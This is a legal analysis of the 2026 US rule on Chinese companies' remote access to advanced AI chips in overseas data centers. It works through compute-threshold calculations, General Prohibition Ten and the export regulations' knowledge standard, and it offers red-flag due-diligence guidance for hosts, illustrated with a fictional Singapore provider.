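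The knowledge condition makes section 744.24 more lenient than the strict-liability requirement for selling the most powerful chips to Chinese-owned companies. A provider does not violate section 744.24 by renting to a front company that deceived it about the company's ownership. However, BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, so a provider that asked its customer nothing will find it harder to claim that it was deceived.

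BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people, because it judged that they do not threaten national security as advanced AI models do. The exclusion is commercially important because large Chinese shopping and video companies run such systems for customers around the world. But the same H100 chip can both rank videos and train a language model. A provider relying on the exclusion therefore needs some way of knowing what its customer runs, and many cloud contracts are written to prevent the provider from looking.

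### Working out the threshold

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The version of the H100 in eight-chip servers performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so the 759th chip takes a provider over the threshold. Rounding can change this by one chip. At a speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, the TPP is 15,832 and the 758th chip is enough. It would be unwise for an operator to let its compliance depend on that difference. The following figures are for a provider that rents out whole servers.

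| H100s provided to covered customers | Aggregate TPP | Over 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 752 (94 servers) | 11,899,648 | No |
| 760 (95 servers) | 12,026,240 | Yes |
| 1,024 (all 128 servers in the fictional case) | 16,203,776 | Yes |

The fictional cluster exceeds the threshold by about 35 percent if Chinese companies use all of it. A provider with newer chips needs fewer of them to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them, or 42 eight-chip servers, are enough.

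Since TPP measures speed, the calculation ignores how long or how heavily a customer uses the chips. On its face, a customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend counts as a larger user under the threshold than one that rents 700 for three years, even though the second gets far more computing done. It is also unclear how a provider should count capacity it sells by the hour to a changing group of customers, some of them Chinese.

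A provider must also add up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network so that they work as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Singapore. Each site provides 7,912,000 TPP, which is under the threshold. If the operator runs the two sites as one system, the total is 15,824,000 TPP and the operator needs a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from what they provide to everyone else. It expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be important subjects for public comment.

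### Changes of use and existing services

Lawfully exported chips can come under section 744.24 later. Suppose, contrary to the email in the fictional case, that the customer is a purely Malaysian company that bought its 128 servers lawfully and used them for its own research. In December 2026 it stops the research and rents all 1,024 chips to an AI company in Shenzhen. This changes the end use of the chips, so the customer needs a license before renting them out. BIS places the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The Singapore company, which runs the servers, may therefore need to make sure somebody has a license, even though it did not buy the chips and had no part in the export.

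BIS set a 90-day licensing period for services that were already running. A data center that was providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies before the rule was published, and wants to continue, must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. As the rule is worded, applying by that date is not enough. The period does not obviously cover a provider that was below the threshold in November and crosses it in January, since that provider was not yet supplying a significant amount when the rule was published. Some press coverage suggested that companies also have 90 days to finish pending chip sales, but the period does not apply to those sales.

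BIS says that an existing provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This phrase has two plausible readings. One is that continuing without a license after February 17 violates the EAR, and export restrictions are an additional consequence. The word "must" supports that reading. The other is that continuing is not itself a violation, but BIS may stop the data center from getting more chips. This reading also has support, because a provider that simply carries on has not exported, reexported or transferred anything since the rule took effect, and has not changed the use of its chips.

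On the first reading, a bank that knows its borrower has missed the deadline could breach GP10 by continuing to finance the servers. On the second, the borrower has a serious commercial problem but GP10 does not apply, because there is no violation. Providers are safer planning around the first reading, because BIS wrote the license as an obligation and would presumably say that it meant one.

The recommender exclusion appears to cover existing services too, because BIS states it right after describing the 90-day period and does not limit it to new customers.

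### How the rule widens General Prohibition Ten

BIS's November rule amended ten parts of the EAR but not Part 736, which contains GP10, so the wording of the prohibition has not changed. The prohibition now covers more situations because there is a new way for a violation involving chips to occur.

In the December example, suppose the Malaysian customer knows that its tenant is Chinese and does not get a license. The servers arrived lawfully and have not moved, but the unlicensed rental is a violation involving them, so GP10 can now apply to people who never provide computing power. The landlord who owns the building may be storing the servers, and a maintenance company that replaces failed chips may be servicing them. A bank that extends its loan against the servers is financing them, and a dealer who takes them at the end of the contract is buying them. Any of these businesses could breach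 GP10 if it knows about the unlicensed rental, depending on how broadly one reads the rule's list of acts.

An outsider's knowledge would be harder to prove here than in a smuggling case. Section 744.24 applies only when the person making the transfer has knowledge, so a bank would violate General Prohibition Ten only if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the operator had rented out too much capacity without a license and that the operator knew who its customers were. A lender that reviewed the operator's customer contracts before approving the loan may know all of this, while a landlord who sees only the electricity bill is unlikely to know any of it.

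GP10 also covers violations that are about to occur. If an operator asks a bank to finance an expansion from 700 H100s to 1,000 for the same Chinese tenant, and tells the bank it does not intend to apply for a license, the bank could breach GP10 by lending while the operator is still below the threshold.

It is less clear which chips the violation involves. When an operator adds the 759th chip to a Chinese customer's allocation, the violation could involve only that chip or all 759. Section 744.24 may go further still, because it refers to items for use in a data center that provides significant computing power to covered companies, without saying that those companies must use the items themselves. Read literally, it requires a license to send a single server for a German customer to a data center that the exporter knows is providing 16 million TPP to Chinese companies. BIS may have intended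 this, since an operator can move customers between machines in seconds. But under this reading, a Chinese tenant in one hall could create licensing problems for unrelated customers in another.

Reducing the rental does not undo a past violation. If the operator cuts its Chinese customer back to 94 servers after a month, it is below the threshold again, but GP10 has no time limit for past violations. Anyone who knows about that month would still need BIS's permission to service the affected hardware. This seems disproportionate to a brief overrun, and BIS might well choose not to pursue one, but a lender with $32 million of servers as collateral would probably want firmer assurance.

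### Rentals before November 2026

Whether GP10 applies to older rentals depends on whether they were lawful at the time. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but Morrison Foerster's doubts about BIS's claims on earlier deployments seem fair. BIS describes the restrictions as new in the same document, and the 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, also weighs against the claim that ordinary commercial rentals were already violations. The May 2025 policy statement does not support that claim either, because it depended on knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

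BIS has a better argument against some arrangements. If a Chinese company chose the servers, paid for them through an intermediary and had sole use of them for their whole working life, BIS could say that the company was the real end user and that the "rental" disguised a sale. The headquarters requirement would then have applied to the original export. An earlier deployment could also have breached a license condition or involved false statements to the exporter about who would use the chips. US officials suspect that the Singapore company Megaspeed passed Nvidia chips to China, and such a case would not depend on whether renting was legal.

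If an ordinary rental to a known Chinese customer ended before November 19, 2026, the provider has a strong argument that there was no violation for GP10 to apply to. A bank or maintenance company involved with the same servers has the same argument. The argument is weaker if someone hid the customer's identity, because there would have been little reason to hide a lawful rental.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

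The main argument for the rule is that the chip controls exist to limit what Chinese companies can do with advanced computing, and a company that rents a cluster can do nearly everything with it that an owner can. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. In the rule itself, BIS argues that a cluster's computing power can be used to train and run models that would help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

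The argument is persuasive on consistency, since it made little sense to require a license for one chip and none for remote use of a thousand. The choice of 12,000,000 TPP as the threshold is more doubtful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer renting 758 H100s, just under the threshold, could get that many hours in about five months. The leading models of late 2026 need far more computing power, so the rule makes training them harder.

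A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers. If the sites do not operate as a unified whole, each provider appears to stay below the threshold and may not know about the others. This arrangement would be awkward for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model would be much easier, since separate copies can serve separate users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than use, although BIS says it is concerned with both.

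A provider could also argue that BIS is really regulating a service, while the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives it power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. On this view, a data center that has always rented out computing power does not change the end use of its chips when it accepts a new tenant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS express power over remote access, but the bill did not become law. Opponents can cite it as a sign that BIS lacked that power. BIS can answer that end-use controls have always depended on what people do with an item and for whom, and that Congress may pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. ECRA also exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of federal regulations, so a provider may be able to make this argument only when defending itself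 against a penalty.

BIS relied on ECRA to issue the rule without first seeking public comment, as Johnson reported. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The fact that other agencies wrote the rule does not affect its legal force, but it may help explain wording such as "face future export restrictions". It also means that BIS officials must interpret wording they did not choose.

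Providers outside the United States also have to consider how other governments respond. China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions or further license requirements. As with the guidance on Huawei's chips, a Malaysian operator could face trouble with China if it drops a Chinese tenant, or with the United States if it keeps one without a license.

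BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise the rule afterwards. The deadline for existing services is only four weeks after comments close, so operators that want to keep large Chinese customers will have to apply under the current rule.

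## What counts as knowledge

Ignorance can be a complete defense for a host, lender or landlord accused of breaching GP10. It helps little against many other export charges because BIS can penalize companies for violations they did not know they were committing, as former BIS assistant secretary Thea Kendler pointed out in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official*. How far the defense goes under GP10 depends on the EAR's definition of knowledge.

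### The definition

Section 772.1 defines knowledge for nearly all of the EAR, including GP10 and section 764.2(e). The term covers both positive knowledge that a circumstance "exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence".

If the customer's director shows the Singapore company the contract under which an Entity List company bought the servers, and admits that nobody applied for a license, the Singapore company has positive knowledge of a violation. Substantial certainty concerns future violations. If the customer has addressed the crates to Shenzhen, booked the flight and said that it will not apply for a license, an unlawful reexport is substantially certain, even though the customer could still change its mind.

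Most disputes are likely to be about whether the company was aware of a high probability of a violation. The EAR do not give a percentage for "high". This threshold is separate from BIS's burden of proof. In an administrative case, BIS needs to show only that the company was more likely than not aware of a high probability.

The definition ends by allowing BIS to infer awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. For example, a manager who sees the Entity List company's name on the purchase contract and files it away has consciously disregarded a fact, while telling the sales staff never to ask who owns a customer would be willful avoidance.

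In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court narrowly defined willful blindness, an idea similar to willful avoidance under the EAR. It held that a person is willfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. Although the case was not about the EAR, a provider could cite it to argue that failing to ask a question is not willful avoidance unless the provider already suspected the answer.

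To breach General Prohibition Ten, the provider must know that a violation has occurred. Knowing that the customer is secretive or has Chinese investors is not enough. The EAR do not address the case of a person who knows all the relevant facts but does not realize that they amount to a violation. That person could argue from the wording that they lacked the required knowledge, but the argument would be weak for a company whose business depends on Nvidia chips, because it is very unlikely to have missed the controls on them.

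### The dispute over "reason to know"

The definition includes variants of the term, "such as 'know,' 'reason to know,' or 'reason to believe'". In ordinary legal usage, a person has reason to know something if a reasonable person with the same information would work it out. That sounds like a test of what a careful company should have realized, whereas the rest of the definition seems to test what the company actually did realize.

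Neither GP10 nor section 764.2(e) uses the phrase "reason to know", but BIS has used it in settlements. According to Baker Botts' *Beyond the Fine*, BIS found in a 2025 settlement that the chip company AOS "knew or had reason to know" of a violation in eleven instances involving goods that ended up with Huawei. In July 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department over exports to China. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes that settlement as an escalation because BIS relied on what the company had "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability", not just on actual knowledge.

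The argument for requiring real awareness is based on the definition's structure. If "reason to know" is only another form of the word "knowledge", it means the same thing, and the person must have had positive knowledge or been aware of a high probability. Officials can write a broader rule when they want one. The Treasury Department's rule on American investment in Chinese technology, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Knowledge* (2024), lists actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and reason to know as three separate alternatives.

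The definition's history also supports this reading. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, traced the definition to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the US law against bribing foreign officials. In 1988, Congress replaced the FCPA's original "reason to know" standard with language about high probability, and the accompanying congressional report explained that mere negligence was not knowledge. The Commerce Department copied the new language into its weapons-related export controls in 1991. A post on NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, dates the language's addition to the EAR to 1996. It seems unlikely that the department adopted the stricter test but meant to restore the old one in a parenthesis.

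The EAR did not borrow the FCPA's exception for actual belief. Under the FCPA, a person who is aware of a high probability that a circumstance exists does not have knowledge if that person actually believes it does not exist. Under the EAR, if the Singapore company sincerely believed its customer's denials, it would have to argue that, because of this belief, it was not aware of a high probability in the first place.

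The opposing argument is that "reason to know" must add something, or it would be redundant. A footnote to the rule on nuclear end uses, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 15*, states that the definition, including the variant "reason to know", "encompasses more than positive knowledge". But awareness of a high probability is already more than positive knowledge, so the footnote fits either reading. Another Commerce Department rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Knowingly*, uses almost the same wording without the variants, which either side could cite as support.

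The regulation's text better supports requiring actual awareness. The settlements do not show otherwise, because the companies agreed to them and no judge has ruled on BIS's theory. In the phrase quoted from the Cadence settlement, "reason to know" even includes awareness of a high probability.

The two readings often lead to the same result, because BIS can point to facts so plain that anyone who had them must have understood them. The readings lead to different results when the company never had the facts. Suppose a public register in Hong Kong would have shown that the customer belonged to a Chinese group, but nothing prompted the Singapore company to look. The company did not know this if knowledge requires awareness, but BIS could argue that it did if knowledge includes what a careful company would have found out.

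### The 2004 proposal

In its 2004 proposal, *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor*, BIS tried to write the broader test into the regulations. Two decades later, Peter Lichtenbaum, the official who signed the proposal, questioned the legal basis for some of BIS's claims about Chinese chips.

Under the proposed definition, a party would have knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was more likely than not. The proposal would also have added the words "inter alia" ("among other things"), so that BIS could infer awareness from evidence other than conscious disregard and willful avoidance, and removed the words "known to a person" from the phrase about disregarding facts. BIS listed both GP10 and section 764.2(e) among the provisions that the new definition would govern.

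BIS described this as a clarification. It believed companies already treated a fact as highly probable once it was more likely than not. Even if the two standards differed, BIS thought the difference would rarely matter, since a business with reason to worry about a sale would either apply for a license or give up the sale.

That reasoning suits an exporter deciding whether to ship, but not the Singapore company, which is already running the servers. Boeing, one of the few companies to notice the problem, warned in BIS's *Record of Comments* that the lower threshold would apply to servicing under GP10. An airline could lose maintenance for a lawfully exported aircraft that might carry thousands of passengers a month. Boeing thought even the existing "high probability" test was too low where flight safety was at stake.

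Most of the criticism was about the threshold. David Kirby of CustomsPoint, a small Texas company, wrote that most people would take "more likely than not" to mean 51 percent or more, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80 to 100 percent. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members made up more than 85 percent of the US industry, compared the new test to flipping a coin. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer equated high probability with "clear and convincing evidence", the standard that courts typically apply before allowing doctors to withdraw life-prolonging treatment from a patient who cannot decide. This comparison gives some idea of how high the threshold might be, but it does not settle the meaning of the EAR, because the cases behind it are about how strongly a party must prove its claim in court rather than what a person must have been thinking.

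Several commenters objected that a reasonable-person test would treat negligence as knowledge. The American Bar Association's international law section feared that the knowledge standard would then differ little from strict liability. It accepted that "known to a person" was clumsy in a definition of knowledge, but wanted BIS to replace it with wording such as "of which the person is actually aware". Otherwise, it argued, BIS could accuse a company of disregarding facts that had never come to the company's attention.

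BIS also wanted to expand its list of warning signs to include orders for spare parts when nothing indicated that the seller had been authorized to ship the original system. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, which included Dell, IBM and Intel, argued that under GP10 a parts supplier would in effect have to assume a violation whenever it lacked proof of its customer's past compliance. A company that repairs other people's AI servers would have had the same difficulty.

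In return, BIS offered companies a safe harbor. A company could report warning signs to BIS before a transaction and explain how it had resolved them. If BIS agreed, the company would have some protection against a later claim that it had knowledge. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days but could take longer, and the company could not apply for a license in the meantime. The company would also lose the protection if it had actually been aware that the problem was more likely than not. The Industry Coalition objected that the safe harbor would cover only companies that could prove they did not need it.

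BIS received 18 comments, half of them from associations. It withdrew the whole proposal on October 18, 2006, in a Federal Register notice of the same name, concluding that the proposal would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective.

A provider can use this episode in its defense. BIS proposed a reasonable-person test, commenters told it that the test would change the law, and it left the existing words in place, including "known to a person". But BIS did not say that the commenters had read the existing definition correctly, and it maintained throughout that "more likely than not" matched its current practice. BIS might therefore still find that a provider had knowledge if it thought there was a 60 percent chance that its customer's servers were diverted.

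### Red flags and the duty to inquire

Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 contains BIS's advice on how to act under the knowledge standard. BIS wrote most of it with sales in mind, but expressly applies it to the prohibition on proceeding with knowledge of a violation, so it is relevant to hosts as well as exporters.

BIS's advice depends on red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an item may be headed for a prohibited use, user or destination. One of BIS's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If the information that reaches a company contains no red flags, the company can rely on what its customer says without verifying it, unless the EAR expressly require verification. Once a red flag appears, the company must investigate.

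After investigating, the company should reassess all the information. It can proceed if it has found a satisfactory explanation, but if it proceeds without one, it risks being found to have had knowledge. BIS advises a company that still has concerns to refrain from the transaction or to send the relevant information to BIS and wait. For a host, refraining may mean switching off machines that a customer is using, a much bigger step than declining an order.

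BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", or cut off information that would normally reach them. Its example is a firm that has its sales force tell customers not to discuss the real end use or end user. Such a policy would not protect the firm from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty. A cloud provider that declines to read its customers' data for privacy reasons is in a different position, because it doesn't normally receive that information. But it would be self-blinding if it told its billing department to stop recording the names of the companies that pay the invoices.

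This advice has limited legal weight, because BIS states that it "does not change or interpret the EAR". The 2004 proposal would have deleted that sentence, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to keep most of it so that companies could tell advice from legal obligation. BIS withdrew the proposal, so the sentence stayed.

Failing to investigate a red flag is therefore not a violation in itself. A host that ignored every warning has not breached GP10 if the chips were never diverted, but if they were, BIS can infer awareness from the ignored warnings. A host that followed each step of the advice and reached the wrong conclusion has a good argument that it lacked knowledge. BIS may still disagree, because the disclaimer means that following the advice is not a safe harbor.

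### How a company learns of a violation

A provider's knowledge probably comes most often from something an employee discovers. A technician replacing a failed power supply might find a Chinese company's asset tag on the chassis. An account manager might receive a support request from an address at an Entity List company. Either is a red flag, and a few such discoveries together could amount to awareness of a high probability that the chips were diverted.

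A warning from a supplier can be stronger, because the supplier may know the terms on which it sold the chips. If the server manufacturer writes that the end-user certificate was false and that it has reported the sale to BIS, the host would find it very hard to claim that it was unaware of a high probability of a violation. A host can also gain knowledge by answering a supplier's questions, for example if it looks into its customer's ownership to fill in a questionnaire. Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected chip suppliers to examine foreign data centers more closely after BIS's May 2025 guidance.

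Whether a press report gives a company knowledge depends on how specific it is. A general article about chip smuggling through Malaysia gives the Singapore company no information about its own servers. An article that names the company's customer is a red flag, and one that reproduces shipping records with serial numbers matching the company's servers may be enough to establish knowledge. An article that nobody at the company has read is not a fact "known to" the company, but a compliance department would be unwise to avoid press coverage for that reason.

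The effect of a letter from BIS depends on its contents. If BIS writes that an identified set of servers reached an Entity List company without a license, the host can hardly deny awareness, even if it believes BIS is mistaken. If the letter only describes the customer as a diversion risk, the host should inquire further. An "is informed" letter concerns future transactions, so it does not by itself show that anyone has already broken the rules. To rely on a public notice, such as the one about Chinese-designed chips, BIS would also need some evidence that the provider had seen it.

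A company that discloses its own suspected violation to BIS creates a dated record of what it knew. Its knowledge dates from when it learned of the problem, which is usually before the disclosure because it had to investigate before writing the report. A provider that learned of a diversion in March, disclosed it in June and kept servicing the servers in between may have documented three months of violations.

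### Unisol and the outside tip

The closest case to the fictional email involved thermal imaging cameras. Thompson, in *Yet Another U.S. Exporter Penalized for Unlicensed Exports*, describes a settlement between BIS and the distributor Unisol International. Unisol had supplied cameras to another company, which tried to ship them to Ecuador. The US government intercepted the shipment, and the other company then told Unisol that the cameras were controlled and needed an export license. Unisol nevertheless sold or transferred similar cameras for export to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without licenses.

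BIS charged Unisol with five violations of section 764.2(e), on the basis that Unisol had acted with knowledge that a violation was about to occur. It could have charged Unisol only with exporting without a license. Unisol agreed to a penalty of $250,000, of which BIS would waive $100,000 if there were no further violations.

Thompson asks whether a warning from outside the company should be enough to establish knowledge, especially as the charging letter did not say whether anyone at Unisol had read it. He concludes that it arguably was enough, because Unisol either read the warning and disregarded the facts in it, or ignored the warning and so avoided learning them. Nothing in BIS's letter indicated that Unisol had followed up or checked the cameras' status itself. Thompson goes further and proposes that exporters should have to take account of any facts reasonably available to them, such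 as a classification on a manufacturer's website, though he accepts that BIS might not find knowledge in such a case.

The case shows that BIS is willing to base a knowledge charge on a tip. It does not establish that any tip is enough, since Unisol settled and no judge ruled on the theory. The tip was also unusually good. It came from a company that had just lost a shipment to the authorities, it concerned the same kind of product, and Unisol could have confirmed it by looking up the cameras' classification or asking BIS.

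The email to the Singapore company may be much weaker evidence of knowledge. It alleges that somebody concealed the true purchaser, a claim the host cannot check against a control list. The sender could be a former employee of the customer with copies of the contracts, or a competitor who wants the customer's business. Unisol was also planning its own exports and could have waited for a license, while the host would have to interrupt a service it had already agreed to provide. These differences make it harder to treat the email alone as knowledge, but they do not excuse the host from following it up, which Unisol apparently failed to do.

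### Whose knowledge counts

BIS's guidance warns that BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer and hold the employer liable, and it does not limit this to managers. But when BIS charged Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports, Export Law Blog noted that neither the definition of knowledge nor section 764.2 explains when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts.

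Under general US agency law, courts usually attribute to a company what its employees and agents learn within the scope of their work, if it is relevant to their duties. If an account manager discovers who owns a customer, the company would normally be treated as knowing it from that day, even if the account manager told nobody. It is less clear whether the company would be treated as knowing what a security guard overhears visitors say about Shenzhen. Courts also make an exception for an employee acting against the company's interests, so the company might not be treated as knowing a customer's identity if a salesperson took a bribe from the customer to hide it.

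It is less clear whether BIS can combine facts known to different employees. Suppose a salesperson at the Singapore company knows that the customer asked to keep a second company's name off the contract. A network engineer sees that nearly all logins come from Shenzhen. An accountant notices that a Hong Kong company with no obvious connection to the customer pays the bills. Each fact alone might have an innocent explanation. But someone who knew all three, and also knew that the second company was on the Entity List, would probably be aware of a high probability that something was wrong.

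No court or agency appears to have decided whether, under the EAR, a company knows what its employees know only collectively, and courts have disagreed about this in other fields. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It approved an instruction that the jury could treat the bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. The court reasoned that companies divide up their work and should not escape liability by dividing up their information too. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court refused to let a jury find that a government contractor had knowledge by combining pieces of innocent information from different employees. That case arose under the False Claims Act, which counts reckless disregard as knowledge and so sets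 a lower bar than the EAR's definition appears to.

The later case seems the better guide to GP10. The EAR require "awareness", and it is hard to say a company was aware of something that nobody in it had realized. Companies raised a related worry in 2004. Sun Microsystems called knowledge an "anthropomorphic concept" that fits badly with a multinational whose staff collect customer information in dozens of countries for unrelated reasons.

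But BIS may not need to combine the facts. In its guidance, BIS advises firms to set up procedures so that responsible senior officials can evaluate what employees know, and warns that failing to do so "could be regarded as a form of self-blinding". If the Singapore company had no way for its engineer to report the logins, BIS could argue that the company willfully avoided the facts. That argument is strong if managers kept the departments apart on purpose, but weaker if the company was merely disorganized, because carelessness is not usually willful.

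### Dating the Singapore company's knowledge

To establish when the company had knowledge, suppose the sixth month of the contract is June and the allegation about the hidden purchaser is true.

In the mildest version, there is no email, but an engineer hears at a conference on June 3 that many of the H100s in Malaysia "really belong to the Chinese". This does not give the company knowledge, because the remark is about a whole country's data centers. If it were enough, every host in Malaysia would have to shut down. If the speaker had named the customer, the remark would be a red flag and the company should ask questions, but it would still fall far short of showing a high probability of a violation. Any knowledge would begin when the company received the answers. If the customer's ownership records arrive on June 20 and reveal the Entity List company behind the purchase, with no sign of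 a license, the company has knowledge from that date.

In the second version, an employee reads the email on June 3. If it comes from the customer's former finance director, with the purchase contract and the false end-user certificate attached, the company is probably aware that day of a high probability that the chips were diverted. If the email is anonymous and has no attachments, it is only a red flag on June 3. If the company then writes to the customer the next morning, and on June 17 the customer refuses to say who paid for the servers, the refusal makes the allegation considerably more credible. The company would be wise to treat itself as having knowledge from June 17 at the latest.

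The two weeks in between are a risk because GP10 has no grace period for an investigation. If BIS later showed that the email alone established knowledge, the company would have been hosting with knowledge since June 3. The company could answer that BIS advises firms in its guidance to inquire before reaching a conclusion, which would make little sense if every red flag were already knowledge. That argument is sensible, but it relies on guidance that BIS says does not interpret the EAR. The safest course is to assume that knowledge began on June 3 and to investigate in days instead of weeks.

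In the last version, a manager reads the same anonymous email on June 3 and, on June 5, tells the staff not to contact the customer about it because "we are better off not knowing". BIS could infer awareness from that instruction, which would date the company's knowledge to June 5 at the latest. BIS could also argue for June 3, since the manager's reason for not asking suggests the manager thought the email was true. The company can no longer rely on the email being weak evidence, because nobody tried to find out whether it was true.

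The manager's reasons for ignoring the accusation would matter a great deal. If the same sender had already made a dozen false accusations about other customers, ignoring the thirteenth would look more like impatience than willful avoidance, and BIS would have a weaker case. If the manager had also made a short call to the customer, the case would be weaker still.

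## Checking customers and hardware for warning signs

A host can settle many doubts about a customer before it accepts their servers, when it would lose only a sale by refusing. The main official list of warning signs is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on May 13, the same day as the guidance on Chinese-designed chips. It contains eleven red flags and seven recommended checks.

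BIS wrote the guidance for chip exporters. Data centers and IaaS providers appear in it mainly as customers for exporters to check. A host can use it to prepare for its suppliers' questions and to check customers who bring their own hardware.

| Who the exporter is checking | Red flags | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of chips or servers | It bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or bought far more afterwards | US controls on these chips began that month, so the company may be buying for someone who no longer can |
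| Buyer of chips or servers | It gives a home address for a large order, has little online presence or inconsistent websites in different languages, or shares premises with a law office, virtual office or shipping company | It may be a shell company |
| Buyer of chips or servers | The installation address is unknown, the buyer will not disclose its headquarters or parent, or the recipient is in an unrelated business such as freight or banking | The real user may be someone else |
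| Buyer of chips or servers | Its address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list, or is in a country that needs a license | The sale may need a license |
| Data center | It cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | The servers may be going elsewhere |
| IaaS provider | It cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China | Chinese companies may use the chips remotely |

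Some of these signs mean little alone. Any AI company founded in 2024, for example, bought no chips before October 2022. But a company's founding date can matter in combination with other facts. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a criminal complaint about ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for certain AI chips. Its owners allegedly sent those chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia.

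### The customer's headquarters and ultimate parent

A host needs to know who owns its customer, because ownership can determine whether the same server requires a license. BIS advises exporters to check a new customer's date of incorporation, ownership and line of business, and to ask for its business license. A host can do the same, starting with the company register and tracing shareholdings up to the ultimate parent. It should also check the names and addresses it finds against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties.

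In the November 2026 rule, BIS states that data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform due diligence on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This duty is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. For example, a 20 percent Chinese stake in a Singapore customer would not normally trigger the license requirement, but the host should still identify the investor and check whether it has more control than a stake of that size would usually give.

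BIS could now argue that data centers must verify ownership even when there are no red flags.

A host cannot limit the check to its largest customers, because the computing threshold applies to the total it provides to all Chinese companies. Twenty Chinese customers with 40 H100s each would have 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit.

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List's restrictions to companies in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027.

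During the suspension, the Entity List does not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, although BIS treats the connection as a red flag. For example, if a listed Turkish company owns 30 percent of a German customer and a listed Emirati company owns 25 percent, those holdings do not trigger a license requirement today. They would if the rule came back into force, because they add up to 55 percent. The suspension matters less for advanced chips going to a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company, because the headquarters requirement already applies.

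The Affiliates Rule would also add a red flag that "creates an affirmative duty", according to BIS as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*. An exporter that knew a foreign party had a listed owner would have to find out how much of the party that owner held. Hosts would be wise to record ownership percentages now, since the rule's suspension ends in about five weeks.

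### The source of the hardware and its export papers

When a customer brings its own servers, the host should ask for the invoice, the shipping and import documents, the end-user certificate, and either the export license or the reason none was needed. Servers that reached a Malaysian company in early 2026 may lack a license for an innocent reason. For servers shipped there after November 19, the customer should be able to point to a license, the exclusion for US-headquartered companies, or the short grace period for goods in transit.

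BIS suggests that exporters record each item's ECCN, the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters of both the buyer and the end user. They should also ask whether the buyer will use the items, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out computing power. If the host can get those answers, it can compare them with what it sees. For example, an end-user certificate for a private research cluster in Penang does not match servers that arrive in Kuala Lumpur for public rental.

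Recent US prosecutions suggest other warning signs. The ALX complaint alleges that documents listed freight forwarders as final recipients and that companies with no stated part in the sale paid for the goods. According to Morrison Foerster, another group allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, and created fake contracts with supposed users in Malaysia and Thailand. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Justice Department case involving at least $160 million of chips, workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand and described the goods as "adapters".

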